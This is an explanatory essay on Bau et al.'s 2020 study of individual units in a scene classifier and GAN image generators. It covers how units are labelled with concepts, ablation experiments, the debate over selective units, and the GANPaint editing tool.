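# Bau et al. (2020) on the Role of Individual Units in Image Classifiers and Generators

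## How the paper matches units to concepts

A deep neural network learns to classify or generate images from examples, without anyone writing down the rules it ends up with. Bau, Zhu and colleagues searched for those rules in the network's smallest parts, its individual units, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2020. They built on several groups' earlier observation that some units in networks trained to classify photographs by scene respond strongly to trees, lamps or airplanes, although the training labels never mark those objects.

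A unit's response to trees might be a coincidence. Many photographs of parks contain trees, so a unit that detects something else about parks would also seem to respond to trees. Or the network might use the response to produce its answer. To find out which, Bau et al. first label what each unit responds to, then rely on those labels in later experiments, where they switch units off or on and observe what changes.

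### Units, layers and generators

The networks in the paper are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across its input, and each filter produces a map of numbers that are high where its pattern appears and low elsewhere. Each filter is a unit, which other authors call a neuron or channel. Filters in later layers take the maps from earlier layers as input, so they can respond to larger and more complicated things than edges or patches of colour. The paper's classifier, which uses a standard design called VGG-16, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It has 13 convolutional layers, and the last one has 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 positions.

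The paper also studies a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a second network learns to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs. The generator has convolutional units too, but they act before the image exists. A unit that is active where a lamp shade will appear is therefore part of the computation that draws the lamp shade, not a detector of it.

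### From crowd workers to a segmentation model

The first labels came from crowd workers, whom Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) recruited for *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. For each unit, the workers saw the active regions of the 60 images that activated it most strongly. They named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Free-form labels suited a first look at what units do, but the method requires people to examine every unit of every network.

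Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this step in *Network Dissection*. They merged several existing image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. People had already labelled everything except the colours, which a program assigned. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, so a computer can compare them directly with a unit's map. This works only for images that have been labelled, so it can't be used directly on the new images a GAN generates.

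In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used a segmentation model, a separately trained network that marks which pixels show which concept, because it can label any image, including one a generator has just made. The 2020 paper uses one such model for both its classifier and its generators. On the 2020 paper's project page, Bau and colleagues note that this also lets them test a classifier on the kind of images it was trained on, whereas the 2017 method had to use the Broden dataset.

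### The procedure, step by step

For each unit of the classifier, Bau and colleagues do the following.

1. They run the network over photographs held back from training and record the unit's output at every position.
2. They set a threshold at the unit's top 1%, the level that its output exceeds at one position in a hundred, counted over all images together.
3. They enlarge the unit's coarse map to image size by interpolation and mark the region above the threshold.
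4. The segmentation model marks where each of 1,825 concepts appears in the same images.
5. They compute an overlap score between the unit's active region and each concept.
6. They label the unit with the concept that scores highest, and count the match only if the score reaches 4%.

The overlap score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\left[\,s_c(x,p) \wedge \left(a_u(x,p) > t_u\right)\right]}{P\left[\,s_c(x,p) \vee \left(a_u(x,p) > t_u\right)\right]}$$

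Here *a* is the output of unit *u* at position *p* of image *x*, *t* is the unit's threshold, and *s* is true where the segmentation model marks concept *c*. *P* is the share of positions, across all images, that meet a given condition. The numerator is the share where the unit's output exceeds *t* and the concept is present, and the denominator is the share where either or both are true. A score of 1 means the two regions coincide, and 0 means they don't overlap.

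The threshold rule changed from paper to paper, so scores from the three papers are not directly comparable. The 2017 paper used the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. *GAN Dissection* chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept, at the level where the unit's activity carried the most information about the concept. The 2020 paper went back to a fixed rule.

The 2020 procedure matches units in the classifier's last convolutional layer to 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 gets the label "airplane" with a score of 9.0%. Because that score seems low, Bau and colleagues tested the unit as an airplane detector on ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled photographs. Using a simple cut-off on its peak output, they distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

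### How to read a score of 4%

A score of a few percent can be well above chance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of positions, as the threshold guarantees, and a concept covers 2%. If the two are unrelated, they overlap on 1% × 2% = 0.02% of positions, and at least one is present on 1% + 2% − 0.02% = 2.98%. The score is then 0.02 / 2.98, or about 0.7%, so a score of 4% is about six times the score expected by chance.

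The 4% threshold is still low. In this example, a unit reaches it once about 11.5% of its active region lies on the concept, even if the rest lies elsewhere.

The size of the concept also limits the maximum score. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of positions and a concept covers 25%. Even if the unit is active only on that concept, the two overlap on 1% of positions out of 25%, so the score is at most 4%. Very rare concepts also limit the score, because most of the unit's active region has to fall outside them. The table gives the arithmetic for a unit active on 1% of positions.

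| Share of positions the concept covers | Score by pure chance | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.04% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 25% | 1.0% | 4% |

A low score can therefore mean a poor match, or a good match with something very common or very rare. The 4% threshold is a convention. Bau and colleagues reported in 2017 that changing it affects how many units count as matched but leaves the ranking of networks stable, so the counts are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute figures.

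The overlap score has done well in later testing. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring a unit's label by corrupting correct labels and checking whether the score fell. The overlap score was one of five that passed, because it falls when a label is too broad or too narrow. They also found that measures using a unit's full range of output did somewhat better on units whose function they knew. A yes-or-no threshold discards information, and no single threshold suits every unit.

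### Where labels go wrong

The method can match a unit only to a concept on its list. In the 2017 work, people described one AlexNet unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the program labelled it "crosswalk". In *GAN Dissection*, a unit of a living-room generator consistently marked the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, but it got no confident label because the segmentation model had no class for that shape. The 2020 list is long, largely because the paper mechanically splits each of 335 object classes into a top, bottom, left and right half. Those 1,340 halves make up most of the list's 1,452 "parts".

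The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its overlap with human markings averages 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. The object average makes the model look worse than it is, because it counts every class equally, however rare, while common things fill most of the pixels. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018), in which Tete Xiao and colleagues introduced the model, gives the same average but also reports that the model labels 77% of object pixels correctly. A label such as "tree" or "building" is probably much more reliable than one for an object that seldom appears. The model can also mislabel unrealistic images. When Bau and colleagues examined an older GAN that drew distorted bedrooms, the segmentation model labeled parts of them as sky and ground.

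Keeping only the best match omits other concepts a unit responds to (later work emphasized such mixed units), and the threshold discards all but the top 1% of the unit's output. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) examined the best single unit for "dog" and for "train" and found that many images containing the object scored zero, often because the unit never crossed its threshold. Even an excellent score is only a correlation and doesn't establish whether the network uses the unit's output.

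### Checking the labels against people

In 2017 Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the labels for units in AlexNet, a smaller and older network, which the team had trained on scenes. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), describes how they compared these labels with phrases that people had written for each unit. Raters first discarded the units whose written phrase they judged inaccurate, which left 194 of the 256 units in the top convolutional layer. Raters then saw fifteen images with the active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing whether a person or the program had supplied it.

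In the top layer, raters judged 71% of the program's labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human ones. The gap was wider in the first layer, at 37% against 82%. It also varied by type of concept. In the top layer, raters accepted 75% of the program's labels for units that respond to objects but only 39% for textures, compared with 96% of the human labels for textures. The comparison favored the human labels because an earlier vote had already removed the bad ones.

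Checking only the top fifteen images is also a lenient test, because it shows whether the concept is present when the unit is active but not whether the unit stays inactive when the concept appears elsewhere. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. On this kind of check, "animal" scores as well as "pet", while the overlap score for "animal" drops to half.

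That check covered hand-marked images. The closest evidence for labels from a segmentation model is in *GAN Dissection*. Human annotators consistently used the same word for 201 of the 512 units in a living-room generator. The program had a confident label for 154 of those, and raters accepted 149. For the five rejected labels, the annotators had looked at 20 top images, while the program's labels were based on 1,000. One unit seemed to match sofas in its top images but mostly matched ceilings in the larger sample, so the program's label may have been more accurate for that unit.

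### Why single units?

A network could store the concept "tree" as a pattern spread over hundreds of units, in which case labels for single units would mean little. Bau and colleagues study single units anyway because, as they explain on the project page for *Network Dissection*, interpretable units suggest that deep networks may not be completely opaque. Single units are also easy to switch off. But in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random mixtures of units look just as meaningful as the units themselves, which would mean that individual units are not special.

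Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by rotating a layer. If a layer had two units, one for trees and one for snow, rotating it by 45 degrees would replace them with two mixtures that each depend on both trees and snow. No information would be lost, because the next layer could reverse the rotation. The experiment applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's top convolutional layer, so each new "unit" was a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the old ones. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and partial rotations caused smaller losses.

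The journal version repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and matches dropped in both. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above a rotated layer, and the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Rotation therefore made the units much harder to match to concepts but had little effect on accuracy after retraining.

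The result counts strongly against Szegedy's view, at least for these networks. Units match human concepts far better than random directions do, and since the rotation does not reduce accuracy, good performance alone cannot explain the match. But random directions are a weak comparison, because nearly all of them blend many units. The test does not rule out that a carefully chosen direction matches "tree" better than any single unit.

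Fong and Vedaldi looked for such directions. For each concept, they learned the weighted combination of units that best marked it in images, then compared it with the best single unit on images set aside for testing. In the top convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on objects, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts. The comparison somewhat favored the combinations, because all their weights were learned from labelled examples, while the single unit was only picked from the layer. Most of the concepts on which the combination did worse were very small objects or had few examples.

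The two findings fit together fairly well, since for most concepts the units with high overlap scores also got large weights in the learned combination. For objects, performance peaked at about 16 units, which suggests that a small group of units often represents a concept. The 2020 paper also finds several units for many concepts, and its main experiments often select 20 units and then remove them, force them on, or remove the rest of the layer instead.

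## Removing units from a scene classifier

To find out whether the network uses the units they had labelled, Bau and colleagues switched off units in the VGG-16 scene classifier and recorded which scenes it could no longer recognize.

The classifier was trained only on labels for types of scene. Five of these types concern aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), and photographs of them don't always include an airplane, yet training produced unit 150, the airplane unit. The removal experiments all use the last convolutional layer, whose units match 51 kinds of object, more than those of any other layer. Units two layers earlier match 28 kinds of object, but slightly more kinds of part.

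### Twenty units for each class

Bau and colleagues remove a unit by setting its output to zero, without retraining the network. They then measure single-class accuracy, for example how well the network distinguishes ski resorts from all other scenes, giving the two groups equal weight. A network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50%, because it would get every other scene right and every ski resort wrong.

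Bau et al. removed each of the 512 units in turn and ranked them by how much each removal lowered the classifier's accuracy on ski resorts. They used training photographs for the ranking and different photographs for the final test, so no unit could rank high because of a quirk in the test images. The four units whose removal lowered accuracy most match snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
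|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units, or 4% of the layer, almost eliminates the network's ability to recognize ski resorts. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, partly because ski resorts are just one of 365 classes. Losing that class completely would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen slightly too.

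The last row of the table shows that the same 20 units are nearly enough by themselves to separate ski resorts from other scenes. They would not make a usable ski resort detector, however, because a balanced score of 77.7% allows many false alarms. If the network mislabeled even 10% of other scenes as ski resorts, a collection with equal numbers of each scene type would produce about 36 false alarms for every real ski resort.

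The pattern holds across the 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowers its single-class accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 points. The 365 lists of 20 have 7,300 entries in total, but the layer has only 512 units, so classes must share units, and each unit is on the list for about 14 classes on average.

### What the labels add

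Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much removing them reduced the classifier's accuracy, without using their labels. The experiment would have shown that each class depends on a few units even if none of those units had matched a concept. Snow, mountains, houses and trees make sense for a ski resort, but people can easily explain why four labels fit a class after seeing them.

Comparing importance with overlap scores across the whole layer gives better evidence. For each unit, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which it was among the four most important units. Units that were important to many classes had higher overlap scores than units that were important to one class or none. If the labels reflected only accidental correlations, there would be little reason to expect this pattern. The pattern is still a correlation, though, and another property, such as how strongly a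 unit connects to the next layer, could raise both its importance and its overlap score.

A stricter test would choose which units to remove by their labels. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) propose removing the units that respond to a given feature and checking that accuracy falls on images containing that feature, in proportion to how selective each unit is. They would also remove directions that represent the same feature across many units, and compare the damage. In the ski resort example, this would mean removing the snow units and testing the network on snowy photographs of every class. Bau et al.'s classifier experiment doesn't do this, although their generator experiments do choose units by their labels.

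### The dispute over selective units

The 2020 results bear on a dispute that began two years earlier. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

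where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average output for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average output for all other classes. The value is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues removed units from three networks and measured the effect on overall error. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (correlation 0.095). In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that effect came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers.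 *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), by Yuta Kanda and colleagues, later supported the finding in a different kind of layer.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, including Bau, replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed the result for overall accuracy, then looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the units in the top convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed.

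Both findings can be true because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by only 0.06 points, so a test of overall accuracy can hardly detect a unit that matters for only a few classes.

The per-class figures need a baseline, since the worst of 365 changes in accuracy will usually be a loss even when the removed unit does little. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the same layer, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing units. They also removed units in groups, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect. They chose and tested these groups on the same images,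 which probably inflates the losses. Bau et al. (2020) used separate images and still found that 20 units account for most of a class's accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the concepts a unit matches predict its function. They used a simple statistical model to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a unit, based on the unit's overlap scores with all the concepts on their list. On units from two networks that were not in its training data, the model was correct 38.7% of the time, with 365 classes to choose from. Predictions based on class selectivity were about as accurate, at 38.1%. This is more direct evidence than the ski resort example that a unit's labels are related to its function.

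### Classes and concepts

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and acknowledged that their results might not extend to selectivity for features. The two kinds of selectivity can differ greatly in a scene classifier. If a unit detects trees perfectly, and trees are equally common in half of the scene types and absent from the rest, its average output for other classes is half its output for the top class, so its class selectivity is only (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.33. Conversely, a unit that responds to several unrelated things found only in ski resorts would have a class selectivity of 1 but might match no concept.

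The two measures are closer in ImageNet because most of its classes are kinds of object. The results of Morcos and colleagues are therefore relevant to concept units, but they don't settle whether the tree and snow units of a scene classifier matter.

### Using a unit and needing it

Removing a unit shows what a finished network depends on. It can't show whether the network had to learn that kind of unit in the first place. To study this second question, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

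$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot (\text{average selectivity})$$

With a negative α, training penalizes class selectivity, and with a positive α it rewards it.

Networks did well with much less selectivity. The accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, rose from 51.6% to 53.6% when average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. A network similar to VGG-16 lost about half a point when selectivity fell by a factor of 5. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks.

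This is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need highly class-selective units. It is compatible with the ski resort result, because a network can depend heavily on units that a differently trained network doesn't need. Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity for classes, however, not overlap with concepts. The closest test for concepts is the 2017 rotation experiment, where mixing a layer's units removed most of their matches to concepts but none of the layer's information. Both experiments suggest that units with clear meanings are one workable solution among several.

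The layer also matters. A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos calculated the highest selectivity that any weighted combination could reach. It generally fell as the penalty grew, but stayed about the same in the last two convolutional layers. Bau and colleagues studied units in the last convolutional layer, where information about classes may be hard to avoid.

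Later work by some of the same researchers is consistent with this. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet. In the early and middle parts of the finished network, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones, but in the last part it did more. Suppressing selectivity in the early and middle parts from the beginning of training impaired the network, while suppressing it after the first pass through the data had little effect. Class-selective units may thus help a network learn even where the finished network could do without them.

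### Freiesleben's objections

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) doubts that networks store human concepts in single units. He sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. He relies on the 2017 network dissection paper and the 2018 removal experiments to argue that the evidence for both conditions is weak. He does not discuss the 2020 paper, whose results affect the strength of some of his objections.

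He first points to low overlap scores. The best examples from 2017 reach only about 30%, and the threshold for a match is 4%. The 2020 scores are no better, and unit 150 scores only 9.0%. But the size of a concept limits the score it can reach, and unit 150 detects airplanes far better than chance. It still misclassifies about one image in seven in a balanced test, which is good for a single unit but worse than one would expect if that unit were the network's whole concept of an airplane.

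He also notes that many units match the same concept, with up to 37 for "airplane" in one ResNet. Several concepts in the 2020 paper also have more than one unit. This counts against the idea that each concept has its own unit, but a small group of units could still represent a concept together, as Fong and Vedaldi's learned combinations suggest.

The weakest objection is that removing units has little effect. Freiesleben cites an average loss of about 8% in class performance after removing a unit, and infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably barely affect the network's ability to detect airplanes. This is doubtful, because when only one unit is missing, others that share its task can compensate. In the 2020 experiment, removing 20 units together brought accuracy on the average class close to chance. The 2020 measure also makes losses look smaller. Zhou and colleagues counted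 only photographs of the class itself, whereas the 2020 test averages accuracy on the class and on everything else, so the same number of missed photographs produces about half the drop.

Freiesleben ends by challenging readers to show him a network in which units are active when human concepts are present and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in prediction. The 2020 classifier only partly meets this challenge. Removing units destroys its ability to recognize a class such as "ski resort", but Bau and colleagues did not test whether removing every snow unit destroys the network's use of snow.

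### Later removal experiments

More recent experiments come closer to that test because they select units by what the units respond to, not by the damage caused by removing them. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, researchers silenced groups of units that prefer faces or other categories in a network trained without category labels. The more strongly a category had activated the silenced face units, the more its recognition suffered, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the change in performance. Silencing only the top 1% of face units in each layer gave a similar correlation of −0.54.

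AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, found a sharper separation. When they suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the model's vision component, face identification fell almost to zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects remained largely intact. Suppressing the units for those other categories barely affected face identification. This is close to what Freiesleben asks for, at least for faces. But the researchers had trained the model to place units with similar responses near one another, so the result may not fully apply to ordinary networks.

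Vision transformers, which have largely replaced convolutional networks in many applications, also depend on particular groups of units. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing groups traced to particular concepts lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points. General visual ability is harder to disable, so, as in the earlier dispute, a network can be robust overall but fragile for a particular category. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, lost its ability to understand the image only after researchers masked 17% to 30% of the 98,304 units in its vision encoder.

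### How an attack changes the important units

Bau and colleagues also used their ranking of units to study adversarial attacks. These attacks make small, calculated changes to an image that a person can't see but that cause the network to misclassify it. In their example, the network correctly classified a photograph as a ski resort, but after the attack it classified the photograph as a bedroom. The attack lowered the activity of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised the activity of units for beds, people's heads and sofas where the photograph showed none of these things.

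Bau et al. then attacked 1,000 images, targeting various false classes, and measured how much each unit's peak output changed. Units important to either the true or the false class changed most. This is partly expected, because an attack has to change the network's prediction and these units affect it most. But the attack could have worked through small changes spread evenly over the layer, and it did not. A stronger test would return the important units to their original values and check whether the network's prediction went back to "ski resort".

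## Switching units off and on in an image generator

A generator's units act before the image exists, whereas a classifier's units respond to an existing image. A generator unit that is active where a tree will appear therefore can't be detecting the tree. Either it helps draw the tree, or it is active because of something else that tends to occur with trees, such as a nearby lawn. Switching the unit off and looking at the new picture can show which explanation is right.

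### Units in a kitchen generator

Bau and colleagues first labelled the units of a Progressive GAN, a standard generator design, trained on 2.21 million photographs of kitchens. The generator turns 512 random numbers into a 256-by-256-pixel image through 15 convolutional layers. They labelled its units as they had the classifier's, except that the segmentation model marked objects in the generated images.

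The classifier's last convolutional layer matched the most kinds of object, but in the kitchen generator the peak comes in the middle, at layer 5. In that layer, 19 units match whole objects, 41 match parts of objects, six match colours and one matches a material. A peak in the middle is roughly what one would expect, since the first layers are close to the random numbers and the last are close to the pixels. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had found the same pattern in a living-room generator. Almost nothing in its first layer matched an object, layers 4 to 7 matched many, and from layer 10 onward the units matched materials, edges and colours.

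A single oven unit is active for ovens of many styles, and a chair unit for kitchen stools of different shapes and colours, so the units don't correspond to fixed patterns of pixels. Unit 314 matches parts of windows, and a simple cut-off on its peak output predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated kitchen will have a large window, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time. But the generator also draws large windows when unit 314 is inactive, so other units can presumably produce them too.

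### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau and colleagues ran the main experiment on a second Progressive GAN, trained on photographs of church exteriors. They ranked the 512 units of layer 4 by their overlap score for "tree" and set the top 20 to zero. This reduced the number of tree pixels in 10,000 random images by 53.3%. The images looked about as realistic as before, and the buildings did not change.

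Unlike in the ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues chose the units by label alone and then measured the effect of switching them off. The experiment therefore tests whether a unit's label predicts what the unit does. For trees it does, but only partly, because almost half of the tree pixels remained. Some units that help generate trees evidently have low overlap scores for "tree", or at least rank below the top 20.

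Bau and colleagues then switched units on, taking the 20 units with the highest overlap score for "door" and raising each one to its own top-1% threshold at a chosen position. If the position was on a building, a door usually appeared in a size and style that suited the wall around it, but nothing happened on a tree. They repeated this at every position of the layer's 8 by 8 map in 10,000 images. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially where there was already a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

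The effect of the door units therefore depends on what the rest of the layer holds, and they don't simply add a fixed picture of a door to the image. *GAN Dissection* had traced how this happens by following the same change through the later layers. The change grew as it passed through the network, peaking at layer 12, and it affected the final layers more near a building than near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short record of a talk on the same work, lists how the later layers suppress the door among its unanswered questions.

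### The walls behind the trees

When the tree units were set to zero, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had computed more of the building than was visible in the original image, and that it therefore models the scene and not just the visible pixels.

Another possible explanation is that removing the tree units leaves a gap in layer 4 with a building on either side, and the later layers fill such gaps with more building. If so, the generator did not represent a wall behind the tree before the units were removed.

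The reported evidence doesn't separate the two explanations, because it consists of pictures made after the removal, and those would look the same either way. Under both, everything needed to draw the wall was already in layer 4, since the later layers have no other source of information about the scene. The explanations differ in whether that information was in the other 492 units at the tree's position or only in the positions around it. The door experiment gives some support to the second possibility, because it shows that later layers fit what they draw to the surroundings.

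The hidden wall is only a reasonable guess until someone tests for it directly. One test would be to examine the building units where a tree appears before removing anything. Another would be to replace the remaining 492 values at that position with average ones and see whether the same wall still appears.

### Forced values and a shared measuring tool

The door result has its own weakness. Each unit does produce its forced value in normal operation, but twenty door units may never all reach that level in a spot where the other units represent sky. The missing door could therefore mean that the generator has learned where doors belong, or only that the later layers have not learned how to respond to this combination.

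Other kinds of generator have a cruder version of this problem. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) show that pushing every internal variable through the same fixed range exaggerates the influence of variables that normally vary little. They calculate an exaggeration of about tenfold for a variable with a typical spread of 0.1, and correct for it by scaling each change to the variable's usual range. Bau and colleagues' thresholds already do something similar for each unit, but not for the combination of units.

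The second problem is that the same segmentation model decides which units count as tree units and later counts the tree pixels. If it regularly mistook large bushes for trees, units that draw bushes would be labeled "tree", removing them would lower the count of "tree" pixels, and the experiment would look just as successful. The model might also fail to recognize a tree that the intervention had only distorted. The published pictures ease both worries because the trees are visibly gone and the buildings remain. But the pictures can't confirm the result for all 10,000 images, and a count by people or by a different segmentation model would have made the 53.3% figure more secure.

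### What came from *GAN Dissection*

The idea of switching a generator's units off and on comes from *GAN Dissection*, which appeared at a conference in 2019. There Bau and colleagues summed up the two interventions in one number, the average causal effect of a set of units *U* on a concept *c*:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}\left[s_c(x_i)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[s_c(x_a)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the image with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the same image with the units removed, and $s_c$ is 1 where the segmentation model marks the concept and 0 elsewhere. The average is taken over images and positions. If trees covered 30% of the picture with the units on and 10% with them off, the effect would be 0.20. Bau and colleagues also divide by how common the concept normally is, so they can compare doors, which are rare, with trees.

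They wanted the set of units with the largest effect. Trying every set is hopeless, because there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Instead they gave each unit a dial, $\alpha_u$, between 0 and 1. At 0 the intervention leaves the unit alone, at 1 it removes the unit or forces it on completely, and in between it does so partially. They then adjusted all the dials together, by gradient descent, to minimize

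$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large effect, and the second penalizes turning up many dials. The search starts from the overlap scores, with the best-matching unit's dial at 1, and ends by keeping the 20 highest dials. For rare concepts, Bau and colleagues focused the search on positions where the object was present or could be made to appear, because most positions in the sky, for example, provide no information about doors.

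This search selects units for their effect, so it is good for finding units that control an object but poor for testing labels. The 2020 paper ranks units by overlap score alone, which is simpler and makes the tree result more informative. The papers also force units to different values. *GAN Dissection* set each unit to its average output at places where the object was present, while the 2020 paper uses a top-1% threshold. The average is arguably closer to what the generator does by itself.

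#### Repairing faulty images

Some units in layer 4 were most active in images with obvious flaws. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated each unit most strongly, picked out 20 such units by eye in about ten minutes, and removed those units. They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, where lower is better. They also asked people which of two versions of an image looked more realistic. The talk record gives different figures with the same pattern.

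| | FID, *GAN Dissection* | FID, *On the Units of GANs* | Raters preferring the changed image to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | 52.87 | – |
| 20 faulty units removed | 27.14 | 32.11 | 72.4% and 79.0% |
| 20 random units removed | 43.17 | 52.27 | 49.9% and 50.8% |

The random removals show that the gain depends on which units are removed. The human ratings are also useful evidence because they don't rely on the segmentation model. But the FID figures describe 10,000 images chosen because they strongly activated the faulty units, so they measure how much the repair helps bad images. The improvement over all of the generator's output would presumably be smaller.

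Bau and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of units. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images that activated it most, out of 200,000, and computed the FID of that group. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 they had picked by eye.

#### The chairs that would not go away

In a generator of conference rooms, removing 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only got smaller and sparser. Windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are harder to remove when they are less optional in a scene. Chairs are all but essential to a conference room, and nearly every bedroom in the training photographs has a window.

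That may be right, but the number of units removed could also explain the result. Every removal used 20 units, and some objects have many more than that. In *GAN Dissection*, one layer of a living-room generator has 65 units that match sofas, and one layer of a dining-room generator has 31 that match tables or their parts. If chairs in conference rooms have a similar number, removing 20 would leave most of the chair units working. Removing 60 or 100 would help to decide between the two explanations.

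### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues built a painting tool, GANPaint, on these units. The user picks a concept such as "tree", "door" or "dome" and brushes over part of a generated image. Each concept is linked to 20 units. Drawing turns those units on in the brushed area, erasing sets them to zero there, and the later layers compute the pixels. In one example from the 2020 paper, the user brushes a dome onto a church and the generator replaces the steeple with it. On their project page, Bau and colleagues describe GANPaint as one of the first GAN tools for editing images, and warn that it doesn't always do what the user wants. For example, a door brushed onto the sky has no effect.

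The tool is also limited to what the generator can draw. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared the objects in generated churches with those in the training photographs and found too few people, cars and fences in the generated images. When they had the generator reconstruct real photographs, it left out large human figures instead of drawing them badly. Switching on any set of units is therefore unlikely to add a convincing crowd in front of a generated church.

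### Concept control in newer generators

Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs for making images from text. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the text, so researchers can now intervene during many passes through the network.

Changing small groups of units still works in these models for some purposes. *Cones* (2023) reports small clusters of units that each correspond to a particular person or object, and combines clusters to put several subjects in one picture. *ConceptPrune* (2024) removes unwanted concepts from Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, by deleting units that specialize in them.

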